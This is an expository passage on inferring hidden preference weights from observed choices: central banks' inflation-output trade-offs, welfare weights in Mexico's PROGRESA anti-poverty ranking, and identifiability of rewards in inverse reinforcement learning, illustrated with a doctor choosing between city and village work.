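Most of the 23 countries had an α of at least 0.70, and Mexico had the lowest, at 0.08. The nine countries with explicit inflation targets averaged 0.71 over the whole period and the others 0.73. Cecchetti, McConnell and Perez-Quiros (2002), in *Policymakers’ Revealed Preferences and the Output–Inflation Variability Trade–off*, also found varied trade-offs but similar weights when they studied European countries in the 15 or so years before the common currency. The slopes of the trade-offs differed dramatically, but most countries had a weight of more than three-quarters on inflation. Cecchetti and colleagues concluded that countries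 joining the currency union would compromise little on their goals, but that a single policy might still suit them badly because their economies respond so differently.

These weights depend on scales, just as the job seeker's did. Cecchetti and Ehrmann measured output by industrial production, which swings more than gross domestic product (GDP), and they warn that this probably makes their values of α too high. If GDP always moved half as much as industrial production, both γ and the ratio of standard deviations would halve, so α/(1 − α) would fall to a quarter of its value. An α of 0.75 would become 0.43, and a bank that had seemed to care mostly about inflation would seem to care mostly about output.

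The observer also has to know the bank's inflation target. The estimates above assume a target of 2 percent everywhere. If Israel's bank was instead aiming for the period's average inflation rate, its α rises from 0.56 to 0.72, because inflation strayed less from that average than from 2 percent. The target can itself be estimated, as Dennis (2004) did in *The Policy Preferences of the US Federal Reserve*, which put the Federal Reserve's implicit target at about 1.4 percent for the period after Paul Volcker became chairman.

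Including more values also changes the estimated weights. In *Inflation Targeting Near 40 across Space and Time*, Addy, Mihailov and Opata (2026) estimated the weights that ten central banks placed on four values (stable inflation, stable output, smooth interest rates and a stable real exchange rate) between 2009 and 2021. The weight on inflation ranged from 39 percent in Canada and New Zealand to 63 percent in Australia. Cecchetti and Ehrmann had estimated 72 percent for Canada. The lower figure doesn't show that Canada's bank came to care less about inflation, because each extra value takes a share of the total. Ghana's bank, for example, placed 46 percent on inflation and 14 percent on output. If those were the only two values, the same ratio would give inflation 77 percent.

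### Did the weights change in the 1990s?

Many central banks adopted inflation targets in the 1990s, and Cecchetti and Ehrmann wanted to know whether the banks' priorities had also changed. Inflation and output both became steadier in most places, but that may have been because the shocks were smaller, so raw outcomes couldn't answer the question. The ratio of their variances avoids this problem because the size of the shocks cancels out.

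In the nine countries that adopted inflation targets, α averaged 0.67 in the five years before the change and 0.79 in the period after it. In New Zealand, it rose from 0.34 to 0.83. In European Union countries without inflation targets, α rose from 0.75 in the late 1980s to 0.83 in the last five years of the data, as they prepared for monetary union. In the other five countries, it fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

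The calculation holds γ fixed over time for each country, so any change in the trade-off is counted as a change in the weights. The researchers tested their models for stability and shortened some samples to achieve it. However, Cecchetti, Flores-Lagunes and Krause (2004), in *Has Monetary Policy Become More Efficient?*, later found signs that the structure of the economy had changed between the 1980s and the 1990s in 16 of 24 countries. *Inferring Policy Objectives from Economic Outcome* (2003) also reports that when Volcker took over the US Federal Reserve, its implicit inflation target and its weight on smooth interest rates both fell, but features of the economy outside its control had changed as well.

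### What a bank's responses can identify

Economists often describe a central bank by its policy rule, which gives the interest rate it sets for each state of the economy. A strong response to inflation does not by itself show that the bank cares a lot about inflation. The two banks facing the oil shock had identical weights, yet one tightened while the other loosened.

Dennis (2000), in *Steps Toward Identifying Central Bank Policy Preferences*, works out what an observer needs in addition to the rule. The procedure has three steps:

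1. Identify the equations that govern output and inflation, including the part played by expectations. Expectations add unknowns without adding data, so the observer needs more outside restrictions than in an ordinary model.
2. Separate the effect of interest rates from the effects of the things the bank responds to. If the bank sets rates entirely from last quarter's inflation and output, rates never move independently of those two. The observer then needs a further restriction, such as knowing that one of them has no direct effect on output. Unpredictable departures from the rule also solve the problem.
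3. Work backwards from the coefficients in the rule to the weights that would make that rule the best one.

In the last step, a rule with b coefficients can identify at most b weights. Suppose a central bank cares about inflation, output and smooth interest rates. Fixing the weight on inflation at 1 leaves two weights to find. If the bank responds to both inflation and output, its rule has two coefficients, which may be enough. If it responds only to output, its rule has one coefficient, and many combinations of the two weights fit equally well.

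Having enough coefficients doesn't guarantee that the observer can infer the weights. In one of Dennis's examples, the rule has two coefficients and there are two weights to find, but current inflation and output don't depend on their own past values. The data then contain too little variation to identify the equations in the first step, so the observer can't go on to infer the weights. Across the examples, the main obstacle was identifying the structure of the economy, and therefore what the bank could have achieved.

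A central bank may respond to a variable that it doesn't value. *Modelling and Identifying Central Banks Preferences* finds that output affected the Federal Reserve's interest rates from 1983 to 1998 only because output helps to predict inflation, and it rejects the idea that stable output was a goal in its own right. Cecchetti and Ehrmann, whose US data cover almost the same years, gave output a weight of 0.30. The two studies model the economy differently and allow for different goals, so examining the outcomes more closely can't settle the disagreement.

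### If the bank did not do the best it could

All these methods assume that the bank chose the best policy available for its goals. This is a strong assumption, and the formula does not show when the assumption is false.

A bank with an α of 0.75, in an economy where γ is 1, might at its best have an output variance of 9 and an inflation variance of 1. If poor forecasts raise its inflation variance to 4 and leave its output variance unchanged, the standard deviations are 3 for output and 2 for inflation, so the formula gives α/(1 − α) = 1.5 and an α of 0.60. If its forecasts later improve and its inflation variance falls back to 1, the estimate will rise to 0.75, and the bank will seem to have become more averse to inflation even though its preferences haven't changed.

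Cecchetti, Flores-Lagunes and Krause (2004) estimated a frontier for each of 24 countries in 1983–1990 and again in 1991–1998, then measured how far actual outcomes were from it. Policy moved closer to the frontier in 21 countries. Inflation and output became more stable overall in 21 countries, and in 20 of those, better policy accounted for more than 80 percent of the gain. Many central banks must therefore have been some way off the frontier in the 1980s, although the formula for α treats them as being on it. Mistakes that raise both variances in the same proportion leave α unchanged, but there is no particular reason to expect that pattern.

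To combine the two variances into one measure of performance, these researchers needed a weight on inflation for each country. They used 0.8 for most, in line with earlier estimates, and 0.3 for Chile, Greece, Israel and Mexico, reasoning that very high inflation in the 1980s suggested a low weight. Estimating a frontier is supposed to replace exactly this inference from a bad outcome to a low weight. But other plausible weights changed the conclusions for only four countries, so the evidence that policy improved is stronger than the evidence for any particular country's weights.

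The squared term in the loss function also assumes that, with an inflation target of 2 percent, inflation of 1 percent is as bad as inflation of 3 percent. In *Asymmetries in Federal Reserve Objectives*, Kocherlakota argues from US policymakers' projections that they instead regard overshooting their goals for inflation and unemployment as harmful and undershooting them as beneficial.

Researchers can also ask policymakers which outcomes they prefer. In *Revealing monetary policy preferences*, Smith gave officials at the Reserve Bank of New Zealand a series of choices between pairs of outcomes for inflation, GDP, the exchange rate and interest rates. This method needs no model of the economy and does not assume that past policy was the best available. But it measures how officials trade off hypothetical outcomes, and the bank may make different trade-offs when it sets rates.

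### Favoured, or just helped more?

Governments also reveal something about their values when they decide whom to help first. Here the weights apply to people as well as outcomes. A *welfare weight* is the weight a policy places on a benefit to one person relative to the same benefit to another.

Suppose a clinic can treat one of two groups first. Treatment would give each person in group 1 three more years of good health, and each person in group 2 one more year. The clinic serves group 1 first. If it maximises a weighted sum of the benefits, with weights w1 and w2, this requires

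3·w1 ≥ 1·w2, or w1 ≥ w2/3

Group 1's weight could therefore be anything above a third of group 2's. The clinic may favour group 1, value both groups equally, or value a year of health for group 1 half as much as a year for group 2. Serving group 2 first would have been much more informative, since it would require group 2's weight to be at least three times group 1's.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, apply this reasoning to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that the Mexican government started in 1997. It paid households an average of 197 pesos (about $20) a month if they went for regular medical check-ups or kept their children in school, and nearly all complied. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as family structure, language, occupation, income and housing. Indigenous households tended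 to rank high. The researchers wanted to know whether the ranking favoured these households or they simply gained more from the money.

In their model, the value of including household i in the programme is

w(x_i) · (a + b1·Δv_i1 + b2·Δv_i2 + b3·Δv_i3)

The terms mean the following:

- w(x_i) is the household's welfare weight. It depends on income, the number of people, and the age, education and indigenous status of the head of the household.
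- Δv_i1, Δv_i2 and Δv_i3 are the programme's estimated effects on the household's consumption, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days.
- b1, b2 and b3 are the weights on those three outcomes.
- a is the value of giving the household the money, whatever the measured effects.

Only ratios matter, so the researchers set a to 1. They also assume that each household costs the same to include. This is nearly true, because 99 percent of the families they studied were due between 725 and 750 pesos under the payment schedule.

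### The two stages

The first stage estimates how much each household benefits. PROGRESA suits this unusually well because officials introduced it in 1998 in 320 villages chosen at random from 506, and the other 186 did not get it until 2000. Compared with the villages still waiting, the programme raised consumption by about 15 percent on average and cut sick days by 0.165 per child, with almost no effect on missed school days.

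The question is which households gained more, so averages aren't enough. The researchers used data from 6,784 eligible households to estimate how the effects varied with household characteristics, then predicted the effects for each of the 7,767 households in the ranking from those estimates. The gains in consumption were larger for indigenous households and for poorer ones.

In the second stage, a computer searches for the weights that make the actual ranking most likely. As in the model of people choosing bags of candy, each household's chance of coming first is proportional to the exponential of its value. The same rule gives the second-ranked household's chance of coming first among those left after the top one is removed, and so on down the list. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these chances.

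The table shows the results with and without the first stage. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, which is about 1 percent for small differences. Minus signs mean a lower priority or a lower weight.

| Characteristic | Effect on priority, ignoring benefits (log points) | Effect on welfare weight, allowing for benefits (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +60.6 | −17.4 |
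| 10 percent more income | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| One more person | +11.6 | +10.4 |
| Head one year older | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Head finished middle school | −100.7 | −72.7 |

The programme gave indigenous households much higher priority than otherwise similar households, but less than their larger benefits would have justified if everyone's welfare had counted equally. Their implied welfare weight was about 16 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 22.5 to 4.2 log points lower. With equal welfare weights and the same outcome weights, they would have ranked 198.7 log points higher than otherwise similar households, more than three times their actual advantage.

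The other characteristics change much less. The ranking still implies extra weight for families that are poorer, larger or less educated.

The weights on outcomes are less straightforward because families decide how to spend the money. If a household spends it exactly as the government would wish, the government has no reason to value the resulting consumption beyond the money itself, and b1 would be zero. A positive b1 means that the ranking gives consumption more weight than the household does. The estimate was 6.07, and the researchers strongly reject the hypothesis that the programme deferred to families' choices. According to VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), this could happen if officials worried that parents were spending too little on their children. On average, 55 percent of the programme's implied value came from the transfer itself, about 45 percent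 from the effect on consumption, and less than 1 percent from health and schooling.

### Conditions for separating benefits from weights

This separation requires an *exclusion restriction*, meaning that some characteristics affect how much a household benefits but not how much weight it gets. If every characteristic that affected benefits could also affect welfare weights, the ranking could be explained by officials favouring certain families regardless of outcomes.

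For PROGRESA, the researchers used details of who lives in the household, such as the number of men over 55 or women aged 20 to 34. These details predict how much a family gains, but the researchers thought officials were unlikely to care more about a child because of the mix of men and women at home.

Two families with the same income, size and indigenous status, and heads of the same age and education, have the same welfare weight by assumption, even if their mix of adults differs. If the family that would gain more consumption consistently ranks higher in such pairs, the ranking must put some value on consumption. Once the observer knows how much value, they can compare two families whose gains are worth the same but who differ in, say, indigenous status. Any difference in rank then reflects welfare weights.

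Benefits also have to vary. If every household gained the same amount, the observer couldn't tell a low value placed on the outcomes from a high one, because no household would rank higher for gaining more. If benefits varied but the effects on consumption, health and schooling always rose and fell together, the observer could still recover the welfare weights but not the separate weights on the three outcomes.

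An observer who doubts the exclusion restriction can fix some weights and estimate the rest, but the estimates are only as reliable as the fixed weights. For example, they could assume that only health matters and find the welfare weights this implies.

### How far to trust the result

The figure of −17.4 log points is sensitive to the scale used to measure consumption. When the researchers used pesos instead of logarithms, indigenous households had a positive weight, though it was much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. This is the familiar confusion between a weight and a value function. On a log scale, a given number of pesos counts for more in a poorer family, so switching to pesos attributes some of a poor family's advantage to its weight instead of its benefits.

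The sign also turned positive when they used only whether each household qualified, and when they assumed that the programme valued only one outcome. When they left consumption out of the model, the weights were again close to those from the ranking alone. It is safer to conclude that larger benefits explain much, and perhaps all, of the priority for indigenous households. The evidence that the programme gave them less weight is weaker.

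Björkegren and colleagues discuss several other reasons for caution. Officials may have favoured needy families in ways that the measured characteristics don't capture. If those families also spent more of the grant on food, the estimated weight on food consumption would actually reflect the officials' preference for those families. The analysis may also omit some of the programme's effects, such as encouraging families to invest. Families that received money shared some of it with neighbours, which would distort the results if some kinds of household shared more than others. The data come only from poor villages and from families with children in two age groups, so the weights may not apply to Mexicans in general.

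Officials built the score to predict which households were poor, not which would gain most, and village meetings also influenced the choice of households. The method finds weights that are consistent with the resulting ranking, but these may not be weights that anyone held, particularly if officials had different beliefs about the programme's effects.

### The 2003 rule and the residents' survey

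The government expanded PROGRESA in 2003 and revised the score to give more priority to older and smaller households. Applying the same method to the new score gives indigenous households a welfare weight 6.2 log points higher than others, compared with 17.4 log points lower under the old score. The extra weight on poorer households and on less educated ones shrank. Both sets of weights use benefits estimated from the same experiment, so the differences between them come from the change in the score.

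The researchers also asked 429 residents of Mexico in 2023 which of several hypothetical households should receive money. The median answers implied a weight 6.5 log points higher for indigenous households, almost the same as under the 2003 rule. Residents gave children's health more weight than it had in the programme, and more than they expected parents to give it. They also tended to support overriding families' choices in some cases. The survey took place more than two decades after the original ranking, so it can't show whether the programme matched public opinion at the time.

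The researchers then used different sets of weights to work out who would have received the money and what would have happened to them. Every row has the same number of households in the programme, and consumption is converted from the logarithms the researchers report.

| Weights behind the ranking | Priority for indigenous households (log points) | Monthly consumption per person (pesos) | Missed school days per child | Sick days per child |
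|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 ranking | +60.6 | 122 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Equal welfare weights | +198.7 | 124 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Residents' survey | +228.9 | 124 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Only schooling matters | −11.4 | 121 | 0.146 | 0.641 |

The first three rows have very different weights but almost identical average outcomes. An observer who knew only how fully each goal was met could hardly tell them apart, even with a perfect estimate of the frontier. The ranking of individual households made the weights recoverable, because it amounts to thousands of comparisons between families with different benefits. The last row also shows that concern for only one outcome can look like favouritism. A programme that valued only schooling would give priority to richer households, because their gains in attendance were larger.

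### Welfare weights from tax schedules

Economists had already applied similar reasoning to income taxes. Björkegren and colleagues cite Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012) and Hendren (2020), who infer how much weight a government places on people at different incomes from the taxes it charges them. The trade-off comes from how people change their behaviour when taxes change, for example by working less.

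Suppose that giving an extra dollar to low earners through the tax system costs the government $1.20, because some of them work less and pay less tax. Taking a dollar from high earners raises only $0.80, for the same reason. To give low earners a dollar, the government must therefore take $1.50 from high earners. If the government could move money in either direction but chooses not to, the tangency rule implies that it values a dollar for a low earner 1.5 times as much as a dollar for a high earner.

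As with the central banks, this approach assumes that the existing policy is the best one available. It also gives weights that vary only with income, because these studies consider taxes that depend only on income and affect only what people have left to spend. The PROGRESA method extends the idea to policies that depend on several characteristics and affect several outcomes, so it needs an experiment or another way to estimate who gains what.

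## Inferring weights from behaviour over time

The methods so far treat each choice separately. But a choice often affects which options the agent will have later, as when someone moves to another town for a job. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) deals with such behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In IRL, a researcher watches an agent that already behaves competently and tries to work out what reward it is pursuing.

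### A choice that changes later options

Suppose a doctor cares about pay and about service, meaning treating people who would otherwise get no care. At the start of each year she is in one of two *states*, the city or the village. In each state she can choose from some *actions*, and each action determines her score on each value for that year and where she starts the next.

| State | Action | Pay | Service | Next state |
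|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Work at the private hospital | 1 | 0 | City |
| City | Work at the free clinic | 0.8 | 0.5 | City |
| City | Move to the village | 0 | 0 | Village |
| Village | Run the village practice | 0 | 1 | Village |
| Village | Return to the city | 0 | 0 | City |

The step from one state to the next is a *transition*. Here every transition is certain, but in general an action leads to each possible state with some probability. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

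The doctor also *discounts* the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point of pay next year is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the year after is worth 0.81. One point every year forever, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If she starts in the city, working at the hospital forever gives her discounted totals of (10, 0), where the first number is for pay. The clinic gives (8, 5). Moving to the village and staying there gives (0, 9), because she earns nothing in the year of the move. These totals are her satisfaction levels. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives the general definition for a policy π:

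V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here R(s, a) is the list of scores for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and E is an average over whatever is random. The agent prefers the policy with the larger weighted sum of these totals, so the earlier method for finding consistent weights still works.

Suppose she chooses the clinic. Compared with the hospital, she gives up 2 points of pay for 5 of service, so her weight on pay is at most 2.5 times her weight on service. Compared with the village, she gives up 4 points of service for 8 of pay, so her weight on pay is at least half her weight on service.

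This range depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.5, the totals would be (2, 0) for the hospital, (1.6, 1) for the clinic and (0, 1) for the village. The clinic would then offer as much service as the village and more pay, so turning down the village would be consistent with any weights and the lower limit of 0.5 would disappear. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats the discount factor as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or information.

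### Randomised policies fill the dents

One of the farmer's plans was on the frontier even though it wasn't optimal under any weights. This can't happen with expected totals if the agent can randomise.

Suppose the clinic scored only 0.5 for pay and 0.4 for service, for totals of (5, 4). No weights would make it the best of the three careers, although neither of the others beats it on both values. But if the doctor tossed a coin at the start and then committed to either the hospital or the village, her expected totals would be (5, 4.5), which is as good as the clinic on pay and better on service.

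If she follows policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise, her expected totals are p·V(A) + (1 − p)·V(B). The option set is therefore convex, so every point on its frontier is best for some weights.

She can also get many of these mixtures without flipping a coin. With the original scores, a year at the hospital followed by the clinic forever gives (8.2, 4.5). That is one tenth of the hospital's totals plus nine tenths of the clinic's, because the first year makes up a tenth of her discounted future.

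As before, finding weights that fit a choice from a convex set is not evidence that the agent used a weighted sum. The coin-toss argument also assumes that the agent cares only about expected totals. A doctor who dislikes risk might well prefer a career with totals of (5, 4) to a coin toss between two extreme careers.

### When the values are unknown

The observer in this example knows that the doctor cares about pay and service, so they need to find only two weights. In much of IRL, the researcher instead looks for a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and action, without knowing which values produced those numbers. Many reward functions then fit the same behaviour.

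Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this problem degeneracy. A constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with anything the agent does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another trivial solution, which gives a positive reward to whatever action the agent takes in each state and zero to every other action.

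Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives as widely as possible, which linear programming can find efficiently. This avoids constant rewards, but it favours the assumption that the agent's preferences are strong, even though someone who only slightly prefers the clinic would behave in the same way as someone who strongly prefers it.

Even without the trivial solutions, at least two ambiguities remain. One is *positive scaling*. Doubling every reward doubles every total, so it leaves the best policy unchanged, just as doubling all the weights did for the job seeker.

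The other is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, which researchers call its potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole lifetime, the added terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the same policy is still best.

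For example, if the doctor gives pay and service a weight of 1 each, her plain reward for each action is the sum of its two scores. The shaped reward uses Φ = 0 for the city and Φ = 10 for the village.

| Action | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work at the private hospital | 1 | 1 |
| Work at the free clinic | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Move to the village | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Run the village practice | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
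| Return to the city | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

Starting in the city, both rewards give totals of 10 for the hospital, 13 for the clinic and 9 for the village. Starting in the village, returning to work at the clinic beats staying by 1.7 under both. A doctor with the plain reward would therefore behave exactly like one with the shaped reward, even though the first values treating villagers and the second places no value on that but values moving house highly.

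### Which data leave which ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly what remains ambiguous about a reward after unlimited data of various kinds. It treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward into observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*, because the data can only narrow it to a set of possible rewards.

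Some of the sources in the table involve a *softmax* agent, which chooses better actions more often but not always. Its chance of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of the action's expected total, as in the model of people choosing bags of candy.

| Unlimited data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including scaling and shaping |
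| How often a softmax agent takes each action in every state | Shaping, and how an action's reward is spread over its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories, of any length | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole histories | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole histories, plus scaling |

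The second row includes an ambiguity that arises only when outcomes are random and the reward may depend on them. If a grant application has an even chance of success, a reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 2 either way, so we can't tell from the applicant's behaviour which is right.

Comparisons contain more information when the person making them sometimes errs. Suppose the probability of picking each of two histories is proportional to the exponential of its total. Someone who picks the better history 73 percent of the time sees a difference of 1 between the totals, and someone who picks it 88 percent of the time sees a difference of 2. A person who never errs would pick the better history every time in both cases, so the observer would learn only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the errors having exactly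 this form. The observer also has to know how error-prone the person is, since small differences judged carefully can produce the same error rates as large ones judged carelessly. Van der Laan and colleagues note that, for the same reason, an observer can't use behaviour alone to separate the scale of a softmax agent's reward from the randomness of its choices.

### When an ambiguity is harmless

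Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. Write g(R) for the thing the observer wants to compute from it. Skalse and colleagues call the ambiguity tolerable if

f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

In other words, every reward that fits the data must give the same answer.

The observer's data are good enough for imitating the doctor but not for inferring her weights. A program that chooses her best career in the same city and village can use either the plain or the shaped reward, because the clinic is best under both. But the two rewards differ on how much she values a year at the village practice, which is 1 under the plain reward and 0 under the shaped one.

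Most of the sources that Skalse and colleagues study are enough to find an optimal policy in the original environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random. An observer who knows only that someone prefers A to B and B to C can't tell whether that person would take B over an even chance of A or C.

van der Laan and colleagues show that the observer can also measure how much better one policy is than another without identifying the reward. Shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, so it cancels when the observer subtracts one total from another. The clinic beats the village by 4 under both of the doctor's rewards. For a softmax agent, they prove that the logarithm of its choice probabilities can stand in for the unknown reward in these comparisons. The observer can even predict how the agent would behave if some of its options disappeared, provided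 that the remaining actions still lead to the same places and the discount factor stays the same.

Predictions for a different environment are much less secure. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state and an action's transition probabilities differ in the new environment, the data may not constrain that action's average reward there at all. This holds even if the observer knows the exact long-run total reward of every action in the original environment, which is more than the agent's choices could reveal.

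### Watching the agent in a second environment

A change of environment can also help, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose that a new rule sends every village doctor back to the city after one year at the practice and that the reward for each action stays the same wherever the action leads.

Under the plain reward, a doctor who moved at every opportunity would get a total of about 4.7, while staying at the clinic would get her 13, so she would stay. Under the shaped reward, each move brings her another 9, so moving at every opportunity would get her about 47 and she would keep moving. Watching her after the rule change would show which reward is right.

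This argument works only if rewards attach to actions. If the reward for running the practice could depend on where she ended the year, the shaped reward for a year that ended in the city would be 1 + 0 − 10 = −9, and the two rewards would again predict the same behaviour. Potential shaping that can depend on where she ends the year leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, so changing only the transitions can't reveal it.

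Cao and colleagues work with rewards that depend only on the state and the action, and with a softmax agent. In that setting they describe every reward that fits a single policy. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, λ for how random the agent's choices are, and V(s) for the total it expects from state s onwards, including a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Then

r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·(the average of V over the next state)

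For any V, this formula gives exactly one reward function that explains the behaviour. The observer can measure π but not V, so one number per state remains unknown. The doctor, for example, has five actions across the two states, so there are five unknown rewards. Her choice probabilities give two independent numbers for the city and one for the village, which leaves two unknowns, one for each state.

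Cao and colleagues then show that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant by seeing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The constant doesn't matter because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change what the agent does. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not different enough. If an observer could shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second and get the same new reward, that new reward would also fit all the behaviour.

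### The rank condition

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this requirement into a test that a computer can run. Suppose the observer sees two experts with the same reward, or one agent in two environments. The formula above gives two expressions for each r(s, a), one from each environment. Setting them equal removes the unknown reward and leaves one linear equation for every state and action:

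V₁(s) − γ₁·(average of V₁ over the next state) − V₂(s) + γ₂·(average of V₂ over the next state) = λ·log π₂(a|s) − λ·log π₁(a|s)

The observer knows the right-hand side of each equation. With |S| states, the unknowns are the |S| values of V₁ and the |S| values of V₂. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these equations determine all but one of the 2|S| unknowns. The remaining unknown corresponds to the constant.

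In symbols, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Build the block [I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)] for each action and stack the blocks. The condition is

rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1

where the rank is the number of rows that can't be built from the others. The doctor has two states, so the rank must be 3. It is only 2 if the observer sees her twice in the original environment. It rises to 3 if the observer also sees her after the new rule, or sees a doctor with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5.

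If only the discount factor differs, the actions must also lead to sufficiently different states. When every action leads to the same next state, patient and impatient agents choose the same way because their actions don't affect the future.

With three environments the rank must be 3|S| − 1, and with n environments it must be n|S| − 1. A tiny error in estimated transitions can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a version of the test that allows for approximation.

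They also prove that no number of experts is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, including what the agent does. Suppose the doctor enjoys sunny years. She gets the same number of them whatever she does, so adding 5 to her reward in every sunny year, or subtracting 5, would not change her behaviour. This holds even if some of the environments are sunnier than others.

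An observer might still learn whether sunshine makes her prefer one job to another, because she can act on that preference. But the observer can't learn from her choices how much she likes sunshine in itself. The town council's buses raised the same problem, because they scored 100 under every plan.

### Settling the rest by assumption

An observer with only one environment can still infer a unique reward by adding an assumption. Economists have long done this in the field of *dynamic discrete choice*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the field's standard model makes exactly the same predictions as the softmax model in IRL, although economists attribute the apparent randomness to influences on the agent that the observer can't see.

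Their usual assumption is an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. For a shopper, it might be buying nothing, which a researcher could reasonably assume brings no immediate reward. If the anchor's reward is zero and λ is 1, the formula from Cao and colleagues becomes

V(s) = γ·(the average of V after the anchor action) − log π(anchor|s)

This equation has only one solution for V, and V then gives every other reward. Van der Laan and colleagues extend the method to cases where the observer knows only an average reward in each state, such as the average over actions drawn from a reference policy. They also show how to calculate valid confidence intervals while estimating the reward with flexible machine-learning methods.

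Kang stresses that an anchor fixes the level of the reward without restricting what behaviour the model can explain. This is convenient for fitting data, but it also means that an observer can't detect a wrong anchor from the data. Suppose the observer correctly sets the reward for hospital work to 1 but wrongly sets the reward for the village practice to 0. Those two anchors imply exactly the shaped reward in the table, including the reward of 9 for moving.

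Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly make such an assumption by treating V as constant, as if the demonstrator didn't care about the future. If a doctor moved to the village to practise there for decades, these methods would attribute the appeal of those decades to the move itself.

*Adversarial IRL* tries to learn the split between reward and potential from data by training a program to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. According to Kang, this recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity remains.

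Another approach is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose rewards may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because every period can have its own reward. They give an algorithm and prove that it finds the explanation with the fewest changes. It starts at the end of the record and works backwards, extending a period for as long as a single reward can explain it and starting a new period when none can. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance.

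This could help an observer work out when an agent's priorities shifted, as consistency tests did for shoppers. But the priorities may have shifted more often than the simplest explanation requires, so the result is better read as the minimum number of shifts.

These assumptions are still needed with more data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, and proves how accurately a finite sample can estimate it. The estimate gets closer to the chosen reward as data accumulate, even if the agent has a different reward.

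### Why weights on known values are easier to find

An observer who knows the agent's values can rule out most of these alternatives from the start. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the different things a driver has to balance. For the doctor, this reduces five unknown rewards to two unknown weights:

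reward = w_pay × pay + w_service × service

Moving scores 0 on both values, so its reward has to be 0 whatever the weights are. This rules out the shaped reward, which gives 9 for moving. It also rules out every constant reward except zero, and the observer excludes the zero reward by requiring the weights to add up to 1.

If the doctor always takes the best action, the observer is still left with a range of weights, from 0.5 to 2.5 for pay relative to service. A softmax doctor would reveal more. Working at the hospital and working at the clinic both leave her in the city, so her future prospects are the same and only this year's scores matter. If λ is 1 and she chooses the clinic 1.35 times as often as the hospital, then

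0.5·w_service − 0.2·w_pay = log 1.35 = 0.3

Here λ fixes the scale, so the weights don't need to add up to 1. Her other choices give the observer further equations, and setting every weight to 1 satisfies them all.

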